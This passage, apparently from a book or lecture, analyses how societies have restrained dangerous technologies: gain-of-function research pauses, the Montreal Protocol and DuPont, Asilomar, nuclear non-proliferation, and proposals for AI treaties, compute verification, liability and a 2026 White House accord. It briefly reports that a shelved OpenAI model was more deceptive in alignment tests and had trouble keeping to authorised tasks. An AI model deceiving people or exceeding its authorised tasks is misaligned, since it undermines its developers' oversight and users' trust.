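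The calculation depends heavily on the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley judge plausible. The programme breaks even at about 0.077 points if only living Americans are counted. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, so the programme would have to remove roughly 4% of that risk to break even. If the total risk were ten times smaller, it would have to remove 42%, which is much harder to believe.

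Their case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it rests on experience. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens roughly once a century. Reducing the annual probability of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost.

The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI. According to Leigh's lecture, some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations, and his main version justifies more than 8%. But paying for protection is easier than giving up a profitable technology. Shulman and Thornley's programme would let companies keep developing AI, so its favourable result does not show that living people would choose a long pause. The case for a pause could still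 depend on the interests of future generations, because living people would lose the technology's benefits while much of the added safety went to their descendants.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses to learn what might make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to improve vaccines and detect threats earlier. An accident in this research could start a pandemic, so American policy on it is a good test of whether governments can act before a catastrophe.

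In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. In mid-2014 American officials disclosed a series of accidents at government laboratories. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storage room near Washington. Nobody became ill. That October the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions.

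The government acted without a catastrophe, which counts against a strong version of Wiener's theory. The accidents probably helped by giving officials recent examples to think about. It also helped that one government paid for much of the research and could stop it by withholding money. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists dangers from scientific research among those that societies have managed relatively well.

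The pause did not settle how dangerous the research was. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that he would expect a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is about three million times Fouchier's. Without a pandemic to study, neither side could prove the other wrong, and more research of the same kind might not have helped.

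The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review by an expert panel before projects were funded. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, partly because the funding agencies decided which ones to send it. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later.

By then COVID-19 had made a laboratory accident easy to imagine, although scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether one had caused the pandemic. On 5 May 2025, the day before the Biden policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy, due within 120 days. In July the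 National Institutes of Health told scientists to suspend work on dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis that critics said had little chance of causing a pandemic. Officials missed the September deadline for the new policy.

The order fits Sunstein's warning fairly well, because it followed a vivid disaster and imposed a broad ban before officials had worked out the details. But a broad temporary ban may be reasonable if one mistake could kill millions and the research can wait. The two pauses also suggest that lock-in was weak, probably because this research supported no large industry. Their main limitation was that they applied only to federal money, so they could not stop a laboratory that had other sponsors. The 2025 order did call for a plan to cover privately funded research.

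## Dangerous technologies that were restrained

The pauses in pathogen research were short, but governments have restrained some other dangerous technologies for decades. The best-known success is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty in which every country eventually agreed to give up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If fear, greed, aggression and short-term reward usually prevent restraint, in such cases they must have been weak or absent, or something must have made them encourage restraint.

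### The hole over Antarctica

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them in the atmosphere.

1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere unchanged.
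2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
3. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. It is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.
4. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and marine life.

Americans, who used nearly half of the world's CFCs, cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before anyone had shown that ozone was disappearing. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that people could easily picture skin cancer and lost very little by giving up spray cans. Most European governments were content with voluntary codes. The British government was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest CFC producers.

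Talks on a treaty made no progress until 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted this "hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, just before the evidence linking the hole to chlorine came out, so they acted on a danger they did not yet fully understand. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) think the frightening image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend never could have.

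### DuPont changes sides

The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. In the 1970s it dismissed the ozone theory as speculation but promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat. In a 1986 statement, DuPont said it had thought there was time to wait for more research because any ozone loss would be gradual. It spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). It stopped its work on substitutes in the early 1980s, after scientists lowered their estimates of the damage and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. The substitutes cost more, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

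In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. The company has always said that it followed the science, and its own scientists did conclude that year that growing production would destroy a significant amount of ozone. But a limit also suited its business. The American ban on aerosols had left producers with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, even half the volume would bring in two and a half times the revenue. Few competitors had the skill to make the substitutes, and customers would not strongly resist the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty, and a treaty would bind its European competitors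 too.

The same interests limited how far DuPont would go. It told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace. The company wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA wanted it done in ten. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

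Companies still pursued profit, but the ban on CFCs in aerosols and the threat of further rules had already made CFCs a worse business than their substitutes. ICI, which the British government had not pressured, resisted for longer. Once ICI saw the same commercial opportunity, the British government's opposition faded too.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to make boards that needed no cleaning. In 1989 DuPont expected products unrelated to CFCs to take 32% of the market, and in 1993 it expected 49%. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell.

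### What the treaty was worth

Sunstein reports, in 1985 dollars, the EPA's estimates of what the United States would gain from the protocol and from making the same cuts alone.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
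| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The United States stood to gain $1,352 billion if it alone showed restraint (S) and nothing if no country did (P), so fear (P − S) was −$1,352 billion. Sunstein concludes that it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still needed other countries to join in, because acting alone would only have delayed most of the damage.

The benefits look so large partly because the EPA counted deaths from skin cancer up to 2165 and did not discount them much. But the benefits could have been 65 times smaller and still have covered the cost of acting alone. Sunstein's rough estimate for the whole world, which runs only to 2060, is less lopsided, with benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion.

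Sunstein thinks that such calculations drove American policy, and a study by President Reagan's economic advisers did help settle a dispute within the administration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national totals are a poor guide to what politicians will do. The British case supports this objection, because Britain's citizens also stood to avoid skin cancer, yet its government followed ICI's position. The totals may have mattered in Washington because the largest producer was no longer opposing regulation.

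### Bringing in the rest of the world

Developing countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs, wanted more refrigerators, and had not caused the ozone loss. Many also had little to fear from skin cancer, which mainly threatens light-skinned people. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to pay for their switch away from CFCs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to bring in India and China.

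The Montreal Protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members stopped buying the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later stopped buying refrigerators and air conditioners that contained them. They also threatened to stop buying goods made using CFCs, such as electronics, although experts later advised that such a ban would be impractical. South Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and it joined in 1992. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the funding.

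Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and related chemicals called halons fell by 88% in the European Union, by 85% in Japan and to almost nothing in the United States. It nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, where the Montreal Protocol set later deadlines. Every country has now ratified the treaty. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Single years are a misleading guide to this recovery because the ozone hole also varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, as ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported.

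The treaty still depends on monitoring the air for banned chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after the discovery. Future violations may be harder to detect because the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

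### Scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the danger came to look small.

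Biologists compete fiercely to publish first, so they had a motive to break the pause. But the full pause lasted only about seven months, almost everyone worked in the open on public grants, and no biotechnology industry yet stood to lose money. Conscience seems to have started the pause, but other motives helped shape the agreement. Lawyers warned the meeting that scientists could be sued over an accident, and many scientists preferred their own rules to any that Congress might write. The participants also left out biological weapons, which would have been much harder to agree on.

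More recently, in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of life's molecules can come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life builds its proteins from the left-handed kind. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists said immune systems might fail to recognise it, so it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell themselves and gave up that goal.

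The restraint on mirror bacteria came unusually early, which counts against the idea that people act only after a disaster. But there was little incentive to make a mirror bacterium, because it would have few uses that safer mirror molecules could not serve, and it could kill its makers. The warning against making one is not binding. It is two years old and has not yet faced a real test, since it estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

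### Fewer nuclear states than expected

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because governments badly wanted them. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine nuclear powers. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

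Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Inspections reduce the fear that a neighbour is secretly building a bomb. American protection did more than inspections to reassure West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of their own. When South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support, and the programme stopped.

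Self-restraint only partly explains the limited spread of nuclear weapons. The countries that had them kept them and had an obvious interest in stopping others, so even a wish to dominate gave them a reason to support limits on everyone else. The scarcity of bomb materials also helped. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he made his forecast, so he had a reason to choose an alarming one. Comparing that forecast with today's nine nuclear-armed countries therefore overstates what the non-proliferation treaty achieved.

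States that gave up weapons did not always benefit. In the 1990s, Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, but after Russia's invasions of 2014 and 2022, other governments may well see Ukraine as the player that cooperated alone.

### AI companies that held back

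OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' intentions. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

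Conscience may have played a part, but there are other explanations. Customers do not want a model that deceives them, so OpenAI may simply have declined to sell a bad product. It was also preparing to sell shares, which made a scandal or a lawsuit especially costly. California's SB 53 also allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. Under any of these explanations, OpenAI sacrificed little, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

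The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. According to The Next Web (October 2026), this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Most of the danger from hacking falls on people other than Moonshot, so conscience is a more likely motive here than in OpenAI's decision. Liability is a weak explanation, because foreign victims would struggle to sue a Chinese company over a model that anyone can download. Concern about reputation and regulation is more plausible, since governments could restrict a model known for its use in attacks. The loss in performance was also small, and K3.1 Pro still led a ranking of models with public weights in early December.

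In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for people or organisations that gave up substantial value because of harms that would not directly affect them. DuPont hardly meets that standard, because it expected to gain. Moonshot meets it only if the missing hacking skills were worth a lot. The clearest example would be a company that withheld a profitable model that was safe for its customers but dangerous to other people.

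### Was nuclear power restrained too much?

Regulation can also fail by restraining a technology more than people would collectively choose. Many economists and engineers think this happened to nuclear power. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mainly by replacing coal. By contrast, United Nations agencies projected in a 2005 report that the Chernobyl disaster would kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany shut down reactors and burned more coal and gas. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 paper that this caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

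Public dread of radiation was surely one reason for the German decision, but it is harder to say how much regulation contributed to nuclear power's decline elsewhere. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. In a 2020 study of rising construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. But changing safety rules may have caused some of those costs by forcing builders to redo work. Strict rules may also be why so few people have died from nuclear power.

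Even on a cautious reading, nuclear power is evidence against the argument that societies regulate too little. A powerful industry with government support could not prevent heavy regulation of a technology that was probably safer than coal, its main competitor. The habits of mind that lead people to neglect rare catastrophes may have worked against nuclear power, because a reactor accident is vivid, while deaths from coal smoke are spread over millions of people and rarely make the news. Countries also had little competitive pressure to build reactors, since they could burn coal instead and did not risk conquest by doing so.

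### Which cases get counted

Any list of successes depends on who compiled it and why. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget those that never got past planning. His examples include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, nuclear-powered aircraft, and weapons meant to spread radioactive dust. Maas's longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis.

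It is also easy to mistake technical failure for restraint. Armies may have abandoned radioactive dust because it was a poor weapon. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation. He acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle. In a few cases he finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion, so technical failure cannot explain every case.

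Survivorship bias also distorts the record. If a civilisation had destroyed itself with a technology it failed to restrain, nobody would be left to report it. Less extreme disasters leave survivors, but a society that escaped one by luck can appear to have escaped through good judgement. The chemist Paul Crutzen noted in his 1995 Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s. The Montreal Protocol would then have come too late, even with the same politicians and incentives.

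Most of the successes involved giving up something of little value or accepting a short delay. CFCs were barely profitable for DuPont by 1986, and President Nixon gave up biological weapons when the United States already had nuclear ones. The biologists of 1974 waited seven months, and OpenAI waited a few weeks. Nuclear non-proliferation is the main exception, because many countries have gone without a very powerful weapon for half a century. They did so under pressure and protection from stronger states. If the strongest states themselves wanted to develop a technology, no stronger state could pressure or protect them in the same way.

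### Conditions that recur

Comparing only successes cannot show what caused them, because failures might have had the same features. The table therefore also includes two failures, leaded petrol in the 1920s and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Was restraint cheap? | Could others detect violations? | Did a powerful party press for restraint? |
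|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Mostly | Yes, the United States and later DuPont |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly | Yes, leading scientists and their main funder |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | It varied | Mostly | Yes, the nuclear-armed states |
| Leaded petrol | Probably | Yes | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes, the United States and Britain |

Some dangerous technologies were not restrained even though giving them up would have required little sacrifice. Engineers in the 1920s knew that alcohol could also stop engines from knocking, but the companies that sold leaded petrol had no reason to prefer it. Although the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, it broke its promise to give up biological weapons because nobody could check. In all three successes, someone powerful pressed for restraint and others had a fair chance of noticing violations. Each failure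 lacked one of these conditions. Vivid evidence of danger helped with CFCs and nuclear weapons, but the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 acted without such evidence.

Maas lists further features that seem to have helped restrain technologies in the past and that AI mostly lacks, such as a single institution in charge and a long, uncertain path to a useful product. AI companies can sell each improvement as they go, which gives them a reason to make the next one. He also lists public aversion, which he considered weak for AI in 2022. The votes against data centres in 2026 suggest it has since grown.

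Five cases are very weak support for any list of conditions for restraint, particularly when whoever compiles it already knows how each case ended. Suppose that twelve conditions make no difference to restraint and that each is present in half of all cases. Each would still have a one-in-eight chance of being present in all three successes, so on average one or two of the twelve would look like requirements by chance. The cases are also not independent. The United States was the most powerful participant in every success, and the outcomes might have been different if it had opposed restraint.

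## Agreements that change the incentives of states and companies

An agreement can sometimes create pressure for restraint where nobody powerful is pressing for it, or provide a way to tell who is breaking the rules. But its design has to fit a government's motive for pursuing the technology, because inspections that reassure a government afraid of its rivals will not stop one that is determined to dominate.

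### Trade penalties against free riding

Voluntary agreements tend to stay small. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews a standard model of climate agreements in which at most three countries join, however many would benefit. Each member cuts its emissions more deeply as membership grows, so a fourth member would do better to leave and benefit from the cuts the other three would still make.

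A trade penalty can make staying out less attractive, provided that it costs the outsider more than free riding gains and that members are willing to impose it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, express the first condition in a model of N countries. Free trade with a partner is worth b to a country, and a tariff war with that partner is worth c. A country can keep α for itself or give it up to provide a benefit of β to every country, including itself. If all the others have joined, an outsider gains α − β by free riding but loses b − c with each of its N − 1 trading partners. It will therefore want to join if

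(b − c)(N − 1) > α − β.

Even then, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody joins, because a lone member would face tariff wars with everyone. Joining pays only once the number of other members exceeds

(N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / [2(b − c)],

which is always more than half of the other countries. The economist William Nordhaus reached more hopeful results for a "climate club" in 2015, but he assumed that outsiders would not retaliate.

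Barrett and Dannenberg tested their model on students at two German universities, in groups of five. A player gained 3 tokens a round by free riding. A player in tariff wars with all four others lost 12 tokens in one version and 4 in another, so players did better by joining once three others had joined in the first version, and only once all four had in the second. After five rounds in which trade did not depend on contributions, the groups voted four times on whether to link trade to contributions for the next five rounds. Under one rule, a single vote created the link, and nobody had to contribute. Under the other, the link needed three or four votes, depending on the version, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute if it passed. The table shows the results for the last five rounds.

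| Cost of tariff wars | Votes needed | Groups that linked | Contributions with a link | Contributions without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 1, not binding | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 12 tokens | 3, binding | 95% | 99% | 36% |
| 4 tokens | 1, not binding | 75% | 72% | 18% |
| 4 tokens | 4, binding | 75% | 100% | 25% |

The binding rule took longer to work, producing a link in only 40% to 50% of groups at the first vote, compared with 80% to 100% under the one-vote rule. But when groups linked under the one-vote rule and then failed to cooperate, they kept failing or gave up the link in 15 of 18 cases. Barrett and Dannenberg also tried a majority vote that did not bind anyone. It worked no better than the one-vote rule, so the promise seems to have mattered more than the vote.

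Treaties can offer similar protection through a minimum-participation clause, which delays their obligations until enough countries have ratified, so a country that signs early risks little. However, if the minimum is too high, a single country can block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it still has not done so.

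The tariffs in the experiment were automatic, whereas real governments have to choose to impose them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) observes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol was credible because it also kept CFC production from moving to non-members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could refuse any limit for that period that wasn't high enough to cancel the penalty.

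Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization over American steel tariffs. The European Union threatened tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003, less than a year before an election. The threat was credible partly because it targeted only the United States and would not have harmed countries that had kept the rules.

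In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed using trade in a similar way for AI. An international body would certify countries that enforced safety standards. Certified countries would not buy products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries the chips needed to make AI. This might persuade small countries, which would otherwise lose most of their market. It is less likely to persuade the United States and China. Their trade in goods with each other was worth about $580 billion in 2024, and a government that expected AI to bring trillions of dollars or military dominance might accept losing it. The two countries also raised tariffs on each other above 100% in April 2025 and cut them within weeks, which suggests that neither would keep up the most severe penalties for long.

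### Verification against fear

A government that fears being the only one to show restraint needs to find out quickly if its rival cheats. In the stag hunt used earlier, a player who cooperated alone got 1 point, and each player had to be more than 50% sure that the other would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. Suppose inspectors would discover cheating early enough for the victim to respond and get 1.8 points instead. Fear then falls from 1 to 0.2, and each player needs to be only about 17% sure.

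Nuclear inspectors can check compliance with agreements fairly well because bombs need rare materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors weigh and sample declared material, seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of enrichment. They are worse at finding what a country has not declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The agency has since gained wider access, but only in countries that agree to it.

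Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Companies train the leading models on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that satellites can photograph and that use as much electricity as a city. Only a few companies can make these chips, so inspectors could compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centres.

Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing just by counting them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check that it produced those snapshots. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a company's declared chips had taken part in a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance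 of including at least one of them. The proposal would not catch a country that trained the model on hidden chips.

Computing power is also a less stable measure than kilograms of plutonium. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, after four years a fixed limit would permit models that would have needed 64 times as much computing power when the limit was set. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction could reopen the negotiations. They also cannot easily control copies, because once a company has published a model, anyone with enough chips can run it.

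States or companies that fear acting alone can also make promises that bind them only if their rivals do the same. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries did too, and before the Kyoto Protocol it offered to cut emissions by 15% on similar terms. The others rejected both offers, and Europe dropped the tax and settled for a cut of 8%. The conditions protected Europe from acting alone, but they could not bring about wider cuts if the other governments preferred no cuts at all to cuts by everyone.

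Companies sometimes use conditions in the opposite way, to release themselves from a promise. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is understandable if one company's caution would achieve little alone, but when several companies have one, the least careful company can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

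### Liability, insurance and licences against greed

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. This makes it less profitable to risk other people's safety, but no company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

American nuclear power shows the value and limits of insurance. Owners must buy $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to watch the others, and after the Three Mile Island accident they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But the law caps their liability at roughly that total. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion, nearly 12 times as much.

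In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way for courts to make AI companies take account of damage they could never pay for. After a limited accident, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Suppose a risky practice has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion could not pay the other $19 trillion, so the practice exposes everyone else to an expected loss of $19 billion (0.1% of $19 trillion). If the company had to pay an extra $190 billion after the smaller accident, it would face that expected loss itself (10% of $190 billion).

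The arithmetic is correct, but a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and it could act only after the smaller accident had occurred. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay part of the cost earlier, because insurers would charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them. But insurers have little experience to base prices on, and in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers wanted to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

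Under licensing, a regulator can refuse permission until a company has shown that its model or laboratory meets a standard, so licensing, unlike liability, does not depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe to sue. But the regulator must know what standard to set and resist companies that want a lower one, which was difficult even for a substance as familiar as lead. For the largest risks, liability is probably more useful alongside licensing than in place of it, because it gives companies a reason to report and fix dangers that the regulator has missed.

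### Deterrence and denial against aggression

A penalty might restrain a state that wants its rival to lose, even though reassurance does not. In the earlier example, a state that subtracted half of its rival's payoff from its own got 2 points from mutual restraint and 2.5 from pressing ahead alone. A penalty of more than half a point, if it were certain to be imposed, would make restraint the better choice. A state that subtracted all of its rival's payoff would need a penalty of more than 2 points.

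In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this kind of deterrence for AI. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner dominance, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Nuclear deterrence depends on fairly clear events, such as a missile launch, but a government cannot easily tell when an AI project has become threatening enough to sabotage, so it might attack a harmless project or wait too long. The threat would also encourage rivals to hide their data centres, which would make verification harder.

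Denial means trying to make aggression impossible, and the main attempt at this for AI is the American limits on chip sales to China. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind the American ones. But smugglers get around the limits. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The chance to profit also weakens the limits. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip he had previously blocked, in return for 25% of the revenue.

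Both deterrence and denial can increase the fear that other agreements try to reduce. A Chinese official who wants only security has good reason to see a chip ban as an attempt to keep China weak. The ban also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make chips harder to count if it succeeded, because counting depends on there being few suppliers. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that a threat works only if its target is also assured that complying will keep it safe. The United States could therefore offer to relax its chip controls in return for limits that both countries could check. A fearful government might accept, while an aggressive one that refused would still lack the chips.

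### The White House accord

The most prominent American agreement on AI safety so far relies almost entirely on goodwill. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

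The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board review by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

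The accord could reduce fear if the auditors told each company how careful its rivals were, but they report to the board of the company that hired them. It does little about greed, because it has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models, although speed is what competition makes companies most afraid to give up.

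Fear of China helps explain why the government asked for so little. Fortune (2026) reported that in May Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary reviews of new AI models because he did not want to endanger the American lead, although he later signed a revised version.

Even so, the accord may be useful. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Congress could later turn those standards into law. A company could also give its promises some legal force by including them in its safety plan under California's SB 53, which the state can enforce with fines.

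### May competitors agree to slow down?

A binding agreement between companies might do more to ease their fear of slowing down alone, but it might also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules. If they are right, companies that are afraid to slow down alone have no lawful remedy while the government declines to regulate them.

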